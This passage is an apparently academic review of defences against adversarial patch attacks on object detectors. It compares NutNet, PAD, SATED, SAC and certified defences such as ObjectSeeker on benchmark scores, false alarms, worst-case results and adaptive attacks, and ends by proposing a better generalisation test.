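Rotating or recolouring a patch changes its appearance in the photograph but does not produce the kind of pattern another attack would. Augmentation also had little chance to help in this experiment, because training adjusted only a simple classifier and not the network that supplied its features. Wu and colleagues' ordinary YOLOv5 patch detector was not restricted in this way, and its training included colour changes, shifts, rescaling and mixed images. It still reached an AP of only 27 on GAP's hardest patches.

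## Do methods that never train on patches generalise better?

Defences that never train on adversarial patches can generalise much better than SAC, but they don't clearly beat a patch detector with suitable training data. In APDE, the best two, NutNet and PAD, reach about the same person AP as NAPGuard, which trained on patches, but remove more of the harmless scene. Each relies on an assumption about how patches differ from ordinary images, and tends to fail where that assumption is wrong.

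### NutNet and reconstruction error

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (a different group from the Lin and colleagues behind DM-NAP) introduced NutNet in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024). NutNet uses an autoencoder trained on ordinary images, on the assumption that it will reconstruct ordinary scenery well and patches badly, so a large reconstruction error indicates a patch.

NutNet cuts a 416×416 image into 1,024 blocks of 13×13 pixels and reconstructs each one separately with an autoencoder. A patch that takes up little of the image can fill a block, which makes it easier to notice. Lin and colleagues chose this block size because effective patches are usually at least a thirtieth of the image's height. The autoencoder has about 5,000 parameters, compared with over a million in SAC's U-Net.

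Training on clean images alone would not work well, because the autoencoder could simply learn to copy whatever it receives, including patches. Lin and colleagues therefore paste blocks of random noise onto clean images and train the autoencoder to fail on them. If x is a clean image, t the noise, H(x, t) the image with the noise pasted in and E the autoencoder, training minimises

Dist(x, E(x)) + μ(E(H(x, t))) + Dist(σ²(E(H(x, t))), 1)

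Dist measures the difference between its two inputs, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the output's pixel values. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of clean images. The other two are meant to turn any altered image into noise with a mean of zero and a variance of one.

NutNet does train on pasted blocks, though not adversarial ones. Uniform noise worked about as well as Gaussian noise, so the exact distribution seems to matter little. But both are conspicuous textures, so we can't infer much from this about patches that look like ordinary pictures.

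*Increasing Neural-Based Pedestrian Detectors' Robustness to Adversarial Patch Attacks Using Anomaly Localization* (Ilina, Tereshonok and Ziyadinov, 2025) avoids the copying problem without noise by training a network to restore the colours of a greyscale image, which it cannot do by copying the input. The defence then removes parts of the image where the pattern of errors is unusual. In the paper's own test on INRIA-Person, it raised YOLOv3's mAP from 46.79 to 80.97.

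NutNet selects blocks with a high average error, then masks only the high-error pixels within them. With YOLOv3, this raised person AP under AdvPatch from 20.6 to 83.7. Masking whole blocks gave 76.3, probably because it hid harmless pixels around the patch. Using pixel errors alone gave 68.7, because it scattered small false alarms across the image.

The mask can have gaps and still work. When Lin and colleagues masked a random half of the pixels in an AdvPatch patch, YOLOv2's AP rose from 21.8 to 72.2, and masking 90% raised it only slightly further, to 78.3. But random masking is a favourable case because it breaks up the pattern everywhere, while a real defence might miss a whole corner of the patch.

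NutNet also handled larger patches well. The table gives YOLOv2's person AP on INRIA-Person, where the clean score was 84.7. A plain grey patch of the same size shows how much of the loss comes from hiding part of the person.

| Patch height as a share of the person box's diagonal | Undefended | With NutNet | Plain grey patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 32.7 | 76.2 | 79.8 |
| 0.25 | 13.6 | 72.1 | 75.1 |
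| 0.30 | 6.6 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| 0.35 | 3.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| 0.40 | 2.3 | 34.4 | 33.4 |

NutNet's score stays within four points of the grey patch's at every size, so its fall is almost no evidence about how well NutNet finds large patches. The test used only AdvPatch, a conspicuous attack.

### PAD and mismatched regions

*PAD* assumes that a patch is unrelated to its surroundings and differs from them in image quality because it comes from another source. PAD makes a heat map for each of these properties.

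The map for content uses mutual information, which measures how much the pixel values in one window reveal about those in another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

PAD slides a window over the image and averages its mutual information with the windows above, below, left and right. It treats high values as suspicious, although a patch unrelated to its surroundings should score low, and the published method includes no step that reverses the scale. Estimates of mutual information from small windows tend to be too high where pixel values vary a lot, so the resulting map may respond to busy texture.

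PAD makes its map for image quality by recompressing the image as a JPEG at different quality settings and recording how much each pixel changes. JPEG compression converts an image into frequency components and rounds each one to a multiple of some step size. If the step is 10, a component of 23 becomes 20, and compressing the image again with the same step leaves it at 20. If someone pastes in a patch after the first compression, a component of 23 in the patch changes by 3 in the second.

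PAD then averages the two maps, keeps the fifth of the pixels with the highest values, removes isolated specks and fills small gaps. Finally, it blacks out each region outlined by the Segment Anything Model (SAM) if the resulting mask covers at least half of it.

PAD always keeps the hottest fifth of the pixels, so on a clean image it depends on those pixels being scattered enough to erase. A region covering more than 40% of the image cannot be half hot, unless filling the gaps adds enough pixels. PAD's developers say it has no limit on the proportion of the image that patches cover, but keeping only a fifth of the pixels seems to impose one.

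In digital tests, PAD performs almost as well with its compression map alone as with both of its maps. Across five patches with the YOLOv8n detector, it averaged 84.0 mAP with the compression map alone, 78.6 with the mutual-information map alone and 84.4 with both. A printed patch gives a weaker compression signal because the camera captures and compresses it together with the rest of the scene. PAD acknowledges this and reports that mutual information works better on printed patches. Benchmarks with digitally pasted patches, including most of APDE, may therefore overstate PAD's performance in the physical world.

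### Comparison with learned detectors

Zheng and colleagues tested both methods in APDE. The table gives person AP averaged over 11 detectors, the range of AP across the five patch shapes, and the running time per image.

| Defence | Trained on adversarial patches | AP under hiding attacks | AP on clean images | AP across five shapes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | 92.7 | – | – |
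| NutNet | No | 76.5 | 89.4 | 64 to 83 | 71 ms |
| PAD | No | 76.1 | 91.4 | 59 to 85 | About 30 s |
| NAPGuard | Yes | 75.9 | 92.7 | 52 to 79 | 459 ms |
| LGS | No | 71.6 | 86.6 | 31 to 72 | 832 ms |
| SAC | Yes | 60.9 | 92.7 | 4 to 54 | 44 ms |

Local gradients smoothing (LGS) is the older hand-built defence. For APDE, Zheng and colleagues replaced LGS's smoothing step with the masking that the other defences use, so its score reflects how well it locates patches.

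NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard are within 0.6 points of each other under attack, so training on patches does not in itself make a method worse. Relying on a designer's assumption instead of training on patches doesn't guarantee a good result. Jedi averages 58.9 and Zmask, which looks for abnormal activations inside a neural network, averages 56.7, both below SAC.

NAPGuard and NutNet nearly tie overall, but NAPGuard averages higher on the five YOLO detectors (80.3 against 76.3) and NutNet averages higher on the other six (76.7 against 72.3). This is what we would expect if NAPGuard works best on patches similar to those it was trained on, which were mostly T-SEA patches made against YOLO detectors. However, NutNet does better on YOLOv2, and NAPGuard does better on Faster R-CNN.

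The results on the five patch shapes are stronger evidence that the training-free methods generalise. On every shape, NutNet beats NAPGuard by 3 to 12 points and PAD beats it by 1 to 10. NutNet scores between 82 and 83 on the square, circular, dog-shaped and cartoon patches. Both methods score lowest on the rectangular AdvCloak patch, where NutNet scores 64.

However, better training data can reverse this advantage. After retraining on APDE without AdvCloak patches, NAPGuard scored 73.2 on AdvCloak and SAC scored 71.3, both well above NutNet's 64.1 and PAD's 59.0. The comparison seems fair, because the original SAC and NAPGuard have the same AdvCloak scores in both experiments. But the retrained defences had learned from related patches, and a defender who can't collect any would have more reason to choose NutNet or PAD.

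Both methods also did well against an appearing attack. Zheng and colleagues report in the supplement to APDE that NutNet and PAD reduced the AP for false detections of people to zero on all six detectors tested. SAC increased the AP from 23.4 to 24.1 on YOLOv3 and more than doubled it, to 7.0, on SSD. But the test used one patch in scenes without people, so masking too much would not worsen a defence's result.

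### What the extra masking costs

On clean images, NutNet lowers average AP by 3.3 points and PAD lowers it by 1.3, while SAC has no effect and NAPGuard almost none. Lin and colleagues had reported a loss of only 0.4% for NutNet. NutNet's loss is largest on YOLOv7, where clean AP falls from 95.6 to 87.2. Under attack, YOLOv7 scores slightly lower with NutNet (63.7) than without a defence (65.1).

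This matters because most images a detector processes will probably contain no patch. By a rough calculation from the APDE averages, NutNet would outperform NAPGuard overall only if more than about 85% of images were attacked. It would outperform SAC if more than about 17% were attacked, because SAC does much worse on attacked images.

AP doesn't fall when a mask covers a face but the detector still finds the person, so it understates how much a defence removes. Jing and colleagues therefore measured the share of masked pixels that were harmless. Against three natural-looking patches, this share was 64% to 90% for NutNet and 57% to 62% for PAD. NutNet made noticeable false alarms in at least 95% of the images and PAD in at least 87%. Only 3% to 7% of the pixels SAC masked were harmless, but it found at most 4% of the patches.

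False alarms can outweigh the benefit of finding a patch. NutNet found 85% of the patches in a flower-shaped attack, but using it lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 79.7 to 72.8.

Results conflict on how well NutNet works against natural-looking patches. In APDE, NutNet raised AP by 7 points against GNAP and 10 against DM-NAP. Lin and colleagues report a much larger gain, from 47.1 to 78.3, for YOLOv3 against a GNAP patch. But when Jing and colleagues tested six GNAP patches on Faster R-CNN, NutNet lowered average mAP from 65.2 to 62.9, while PAD raised it to 84.7. NutNet found only 8% of the copies of one of these patches.

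Such a failure would make sense, because a 13×13 block from a generated picture of a dog may contain only fur, and an autoencoder that can reconstruct real fur can probably reconstruct generated fur too. Different thresholds could explain why the results disagree. In Lin and colleagues' tests on YOLOv2, raising both thresholds hardly changed the score against a hiding attack but increased the AP of an appearing attack from 1.4 to 45.7.

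PAD also has problems outside digital tests. In APDE's photographs of printed patches, several other defences overtook it because it tended to mark people as patches. Like a patch, a person standing in front of a wall differs from the surroundings, and the compression signal that might have separated the person from the patch is weak in a photograph.

PAD's reported results on physical patches are better. On APRICOT, attacks succeeded in 2.27% of photographs with PAD and 2.17% with SAC, a difference of less than one photograph, even though SAC had trained on other APRICOT images and PAD had not. But an attack counts as successful only if the detector reports the attacker's chosen object, so masking people by mistake would not affect these rates.

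PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. NutNet is fast, but whether it is faster than SAC depends on the test. APDE found it slower than SAC, while Lin and colleagues found that NutNet slowed detection by about 9% and SAC by about 50%.

### Newer training-free defences

Several newer methods try to reduce false alarms or repair the masked area. Their own developers ran the tests described here, and none of the methods is in APDE.

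*Segment and Recover* (Gu and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) keeps PAD's two heat maps but replaces SAM with a faster version, FastSAM, and fills the masked area with plausible image content instead of black. The filling network uses Fourier convolutions, which process the image's features as frequencies so that each output pixel can draw on the whole image. This helps when the hole is large. Gu and Jafarnejadsani report better detection than the defences they compared it with, on patches that include localised noise and printable designs. Because the method finds patches in much the same way as PAD, it probably shares PAD's weaknesses in finding them.

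Jing and colleagues, some of whom developed PAD, went further with SATED. They give a multimodal language model, which handles both images and text, a written description of adversarial patches as limited in area, designed to mislead a model, and mismatched with the scene in content or style. The model scans the image for candidates and checks whether each makes sense in context. It returns boxes and points around the candidates it hasn't ruled out, an explanation, and an instruction for repairing the image. A newer version of SAM turns the boxes and points into masks, and an image generator repaints the masked areas.

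SATED's mAP ranged from 88.1 to 96.7 across 11 patches and three detectors. It averaged 91.0 on the six GNAP patches with Faster R-CNN, compared with 84.7 for PAD. Jing and colleagues compared false alarms for three attacks, and in each one at most 4% of the pixels SATED masked were harmless.

Much of SATED's lead over PAD comes from repainting the image. On four patches tested with YOLOv8n, PAD averaged 77.9 mAP, SATED with black masks 83.2 and the full version 91.6. Better masks therefore account for about five points and repainting for more than eight. PAD might gain from repainting too, although its false alarms would make the generator replace real parts of the scene.

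SATED relies on patches looking out of place, so a patch that resembles a shirt logo or a poster might escape detection, because such pictures belong in a street scene. The language model may have learned about adversarial patches from its general training data, so "training-free" means only that nobody trained it specifically for this task. SATED runs three large models on each image, and Jing and colleagues report no running time.

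*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) defends image classifiers by looking for a patch's influence on the model instead of its appearance. For each class, it breaks the classifier's internal activations into a small set of recurring patterns, or concepts, and ranks them by how strongly they affect the output. In a new image, it takes the top two concepts for the predicted class and blurs the 5% of pixels that activate each one most. If a patch has caused the classifier to predict "toaster", the defence blurs the pixels that most strongly activate the top two toaster concepts.

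The idea is appealing because a patch must influence the model to do harm, whatever it looks like. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the defence restored the correct answer for 94% to 96% of successfully attacked images, with patches covering 1% to 3% of the picture. PatchCleanser, which masks different areas in turn and compares the classifier's answers, restored 90% to 92%. Mehrotra and colleagues had reduced PatchCleanser's number of masks from six to three, which may have weakened it.

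The defence works without being given the patch size, but at these settings it can blur at most 10% of the image, so larger patches would stay partly visible. The largest patches tested covered 3% of the image. The defence also blurs clean images, which reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 97.9%. Extending it to object detectors would be harder, because a detector makes many predictions at once and a hiding attack produces no wrong label whose concepts the defence could blur.

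## Does robustness on the training patches predict robustness beyond them?

Robustness on the training patches does not reliably predict robustness beyond them. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC and Ad-YOLO on the same APDE images, the two defences performed almost equally on five attacks from the training set, averaging 73.9 and 74.2 person AP. On AdvCloak, which was not in the training set, SAC scored 71.3 and Ad-YOLO scored 22.4.

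### Average and worst-case scores

A defence has a score on patches like those it trained on, an average score over unseen patches, and a score on the unseen patch it handles worst. The last score matters most for security, because an attacker who can try several patches will use the one that works best.

SAC did very well on patches like its training patches, recovering 86% of the lost mAP on 100×100 squares. APDE provides the other two scores. The table gives person AP under hiding attacks. For the middle column, we average the lowest AP of each of the 11 detectors under any attack.

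| Defence | Average over all attacks | Average of each detector's lowest score | Lowest score of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 69.3 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 66.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 64.7 | 46.9 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 41.5 | 20.6 |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard nearly tie on average, but their lowest scores differ by up to 15 points. SAC trails NutNet by 16 points on average and by 35 in the worst case.

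The lowest score depends partly on the detector. SAC and NutNet both score lowest with DDETR, which averages only 4.6 AP under attack without a defence. An attacker can choose the patch but usually not the detector, so the middle column is a better measure of how much the choice of patch matters. By this measure, that choice lowers SAC's score by 19 points and NutNet's by 7.

Even a defense's lowest benchmark score probably overstates its true worst-case performance, because testing more patches can lower the minimum but not raise it. APDE's main comparison, for example, leaves out AdvCloak, on which SAC scored 4.2 before retraining. Including AdvCloak would not change NutNet's minimum, since NutNet scored 64.1 on it in Zheng and colleagues' supplement.

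A different weakness of the average is that it depends on the mix of attacks in the benchmark. Three of the eight attacks in APDE's main comparison are versions of T-SEA. Weak attacks can also raise the average of a defence that does nothing against them. In the five-attack comparison, SAC's two best scores, 73 and 71, were on the naturalistic patches that it almost completely missed.

Averaging over viewing conditions can also hide failures. In APDE's photographs of printed patches, the defences' AP was 30% to 50% lower when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera than at other angles. An average over all angles from −90 to 90 degrees therefore overstates how well the defences work when the patch is most visible.

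Lin and colleagues, who developed NutNet, found an even larger difference between NutNet and SAC. They tested eight patches on YOLOv2, each with and without changes such as blurring and rotation. Person AP ranged from 65 to 80 with NutNet and from 23 to 69 with SAC. SAC did worse than no defence in 11 of the 16 tests.

That result conflicts with APDE, where SAC raised YOLOv2's average from 22 to 52. Lin and colleagues' patches were weaker. The undefended detector still averaged about 51 AP against them, so SAC had less to recover. Their version of SAC also raised AP on clean images from 84.7 to 88.5. Masking alone can't easily explain that gain, so some other difference in how they processed the images may have affected their SAC scores.

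### SAC's conflicting results under adaptive attack

Liu and colleagues found that adapting the attack to SAC hardly helped the attacker. With 100×100 patches on COCO, mAP fell only from 45.0 to 44.0. But Zheng and colleagues reused this adaptive attack in APDE and found that it easily bypassed SAC. They report this only in a graph, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The two tests used the attack under very different conditions.

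| | Liu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Made for one image and one position | Universal, made to work on many images |
| Placement | Random | On every labelled person |
| Number per image | One | One for each person |
| Size | A width on SAC's list | Often not on SAC's list |
| Score | mAP over all object classes | AP for people |

The harm in Liu and colleagues' test is not an upper limit on the harm in APDE, even though they argue that an attack tailored to one image is strictly stronger than a universal one. Their argument holds if everything else is equal, because an attacker who can tailor the patch could always choose the universal one. But in APDE the patches sit on the objects the detector has to find, and a group of people carries several patches, although SAC's shape completion assumes one.

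Their scores are also averages over three rounds of random patch positions. An attacker who can choose the position will do at least as well as the average, and may do much better.

Both results can therefore be correct. The 2022 test supports the claim that SAC keeps about 90% of its clean COCO mAP against a single 100×100 square at a random position, but not the same claim about patches that people wear. Zheng and colleagues' result is the better guide to worn patches, though without exact scores we can't tell how much protection remains.

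A small drop in score from a non-adaptive to an adaptive attack can mean that a defence is hard to fool, or that it was already failing against the non-adaptive attack. In Lin and colleagues' adaptive test with YOLOv3, SAC scored 45.6 to 48.0 AP against ordinary AdvPatch patches and 43.7 against adaptive ones. The drop is only a few points, but the clean score was 96.1, so ordinary patches had already cut it by about half.

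NutNet's adaptive results follow a similar pattern to SAC's. In Lin and colleagues' own tests, NutNet kept AP between 76.9 and 85.2 against adaptive patches on three YOLO detectors. Patches that evaded NutNet better did much less harm to an undefended YOLOv3, which scored 63.0 against them and 20.6 against the original patch. Lin and colleagues conclude that evading NutNet and fooling the detector are conflicting goals. But when Zheng and colleagues reused this attack, they found NutNet more vulnerable than PAD and DIFFender, which locates and repairs patches with a diffusion model.

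A defense may score well against an adaptive attack only because the attack was weak. *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022) tested a hand-designed filter on simulated driving scenes. The filter scored 44.3 mAP against an ordinary attack, 43.3 against one adaptive attack and 38.0 against another. Testing only the first adaptive attack would have suggested that adapting made almost no difference.

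The same caution applies to PAD's robustness in APDE. Zheng and colleagues attribute it partly to PAD's segmentation model, which makes it hard to compute the gradients that an adaptive attack normally uses. An attack that doesn't need those gradients might do better against PAD.

### Finding the patch and stopping the attack

The defence that locates patches most accurately is not always the one that best stops attacks, although some developers judge defences mainly by this accuracy. In APDE, NAPGuard locates patches most accurately by a wide margin, but attacks succeed least often against NutNet, whose masks are only average in accuracy.

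In the T-SEA results, mask accuracy and protection are only loosely related. The masks from NutNet, SAC, Ad-YOLO and PAD all overlap the true patches by 18% to 24%, but SAC raises person AP by 12 points, Ad-YOLO by 20, NutNet by 31 and PAD by 37.

One reason is that the overlap score treats missed patch pixels and false alarms alike. For a patch of 10,000 pixels, a mask that covers the whole patch plus 10,000 pixels of background has an overlap of 50%, and so does a mask that covers half of the patch and nothing else. The first mask removes the whole attack along with some of the background, while the second leaves 5,000 adversarial pixels in the image.

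Lin and colleagues used a measure that counts only missed pixels:

coverage = (patch pixels that the defence masks) / (all patch pixels)

On rotated, scaled and otherwise altered AdvPatch patches, NutNet's coverage was 97%, SAC's 53% and Jedi's 39%. In APDE, NutNet's masks overlapped AdvPatch patches by only 21%. If its coverage was also 97% there, it must have masked about 3.7 harmless pixels for every patch pixel. That would explain how NutNet can protect the detector well with inaccurate masks. But coverage is also inadequate on its own, because a defence that blacked out the whole image would score 100%.

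Zheng and colleagues recommend judging defences by the AP of the attacked object, which agrees well with attack success rates in their tests. Both measures depend on whether the detector finds the person, so their agreement is unsurprising, but they do capture what a user of the system cares about.

Mask accuracy still helps explain why a defence succeeds or fails. SAC's AP under GNAP looks respectable, for example, even though SAC barely marked the patches. AP measures how well the whole system works against a given attack, while the overlap between the predicted mask and the patch helps show whether the segmenter contributed.

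### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The proof does not cover patches outside those limits.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is a certified defence against hiding attacks that does not need to locate the patch. It divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it runs the detector twice, with a different side blacked out each time, for 120 runs in total. If a line does not cross the patch, one of its two masked images contains no adversarial pixels, so the attacker cannot change what the detector finds in that image.

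ObjectSeeker adds the boxes from the masked images to those from the original image. To avoid duplicates, it drops a box from a masked image if an original box with the same label covers more than a fraction τ of it, with τ set to 0.6. The attacker can influence the original boxes, so the proof has to show that dropping a box is safe. If b is the dropped box and g is the object's true box, the original box that replaces b must cover more than this share of the object:

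(τ|b| − |b \ g|) / |g|

Here |b| is the area of b, and b \ g is the part of b outside the true box. The formula holds because the original box overlaps b by an area of more than τ|b|, and at most |b \ g| of that overlap can lie outside the true box. For example, if the detector finds 60% of a pedestrian and draws a box exactly around that part, the guaranteed share is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

In their main tests, Xiang and colleagues count an object as certified if the guaranteed share is above zero. This guarantees only that the final output includes a box with the correct label that overlaps the object, even if only slightly, a much weaker standard than the 0.5 overlap used for AP.

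ObjectSeeker can run without any information about the patch, but its proof requires knowing the possible sizes, shapes, positions and number of patches. Xiang and colleagues state that "patch-agnostic certification" is impossible, because no proof can cover an attacker with unlimited abilities. The table gives the percentage of objects in PASCAL VOC that they could certify against one square patch covering 1% of the image, with the detector set to find 80% of objects in clean images. DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence, raises an alarm instead of restoring the missing boxes.

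| Patch position | ObjectSeeker | DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9 | 32.7 |
| Close to the object | 46.7 | 25.1 |
| Overlapping the object | 18.0 | 12.0 |

ObjectSeeker's figures include a guarantee that the label is correct, but DetectorGuard's do not. Patch position matters a great deal for both, which is another reason not to treat SAC's results at random positions as evidence about patches on people.

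The shape of the patch matters much less. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the square with rectangles of the same area, up to 16 times as long as they were wide, ObjectSeeker still certified 17% to 21% of objects against overlapping patches. Splitting the same area into two square patches reduced the figure to 5.1% in a test on 200 images. Certifying against two patches also required masks for every pair of lines, which greatly increases the number of detector runs.

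The true worst case lies between the certified percentage and the benchmark minimum. It may be above the certified percentage because the detector may still find objects that the proof doesn't cover, and below the benchmark minimum because a better attack may exist. The gap between the two can be wide.

Zheng and colleagues also measured the certified defences' actual performance, rather than their guaranteed performance, against one T-SEA patch on YOLOv3. DetectorGuard scored 68.5 AP and ObjectSeeker 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet. A certified defence can therefore do worse than an uncertified one on the patches in a benchmark, but NutNet's higher score against this attack doesn't guarantee its performance on other patches. Zheng and colleagues give no scores for the certified defences with three patches, but note that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the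 number of patches.

The guarantee also covers only missed objects. ObjectSeeker can add back boxes that an attack removed, but it has no way to delete false ones. In Lin and colleagues' test of an appearing attack on YOLOv3, it increased the AP for false stop signs from 80.6 to 98.7.

### A test that would measure the gap

A good test of generalisation would report scores on familiar and unseen patches separately, as *The Unseen Adversaries* does. It would start with patches like those in the training set and change one property at a time. With six properties and five values for each, this would take 25 conditions, whereas testing every combination would take 15,625. Changing one property at a time would miss effects that appear only when two properties change together, so the test should also include a few conditions that change two at once. For example, testing PGD and AdvCloak textures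 on both squares and rectangles would show whether SAC's failure on AdvCloak depends on texture, shape or the two together.

The test should also hold out whole families of attacks, because an attack closely related to a training attack is a weak test of generalisation. The eight attacks in APDE's main comparison form only about five families. At least one held-out family should consist of attacks that cover most of an object's surface because, as *PBCAT* points out, most defences address only patches, the simplest form of physical attack.

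The true-mask ceiling is needed to tell whether a low score is the segmenter's fault. If U is the undefended score, A the score with the defence and C the ceiling, the share of the recoverable loss that the defence restores is

R = (A − U) / (C − U)

In Lin and colleagues' test of patch sizes, whether NutNet appears to generalise across sizes depends on the choice of C. From the smallest patches to the largest, its R falls from 84% to 39% if C is the clean score, but rises from 92% to 103% if C is the score with a plain grey patch of the same size. R becomes unstable when an attack does little damage, because U is then close to C, so the test should report AP as well.

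Researchers should report each detector's worst score as well as its average. They should then repeat the tests on held-out families with several adaptive attacks and report the most damaging one. Publishing the scores as numbers would make later comparisons much easier.

The table shows how far the main studies went.

| Step | Liu and colleagues (SAC) | Xu and colleagues (PatchZero) | Lin and colleagues (NutNet) | Zheng and colleagues (APDE) |
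|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one property at a time | Shape, size, pixel budget and algorithm | Algorithm and size | Size | Size and number |
| Hold out attack families | Partly, as MIM is close to PGD | Yes, in image classification | Yes, as it trains on no adversarial patches | Two similar attacks, after retraining |
| Report a true-mask ceiling | No | Yes, in several tests | Approximately, with grey patches for one attack | No |
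| Report the worst case | By condition, but averaged over positions | By attack | By attack and detector | Yes, but without AdvCloak |
| Use adaptive attacks on unseen patches | Yes | Not on the held-out Carlini-Wagner attack | Yes, on three detectors | Yes, but not after retraining |

Lin and colleagues came closest to completing all five steps. But they never trained NutNet on adversarial patches, so it has no score on training patches to compare with its score on new ones. No study of a segmenter trained on patches combines held-out attack families, a true-mask ceiling and adaptive attacks on the held-out patches.
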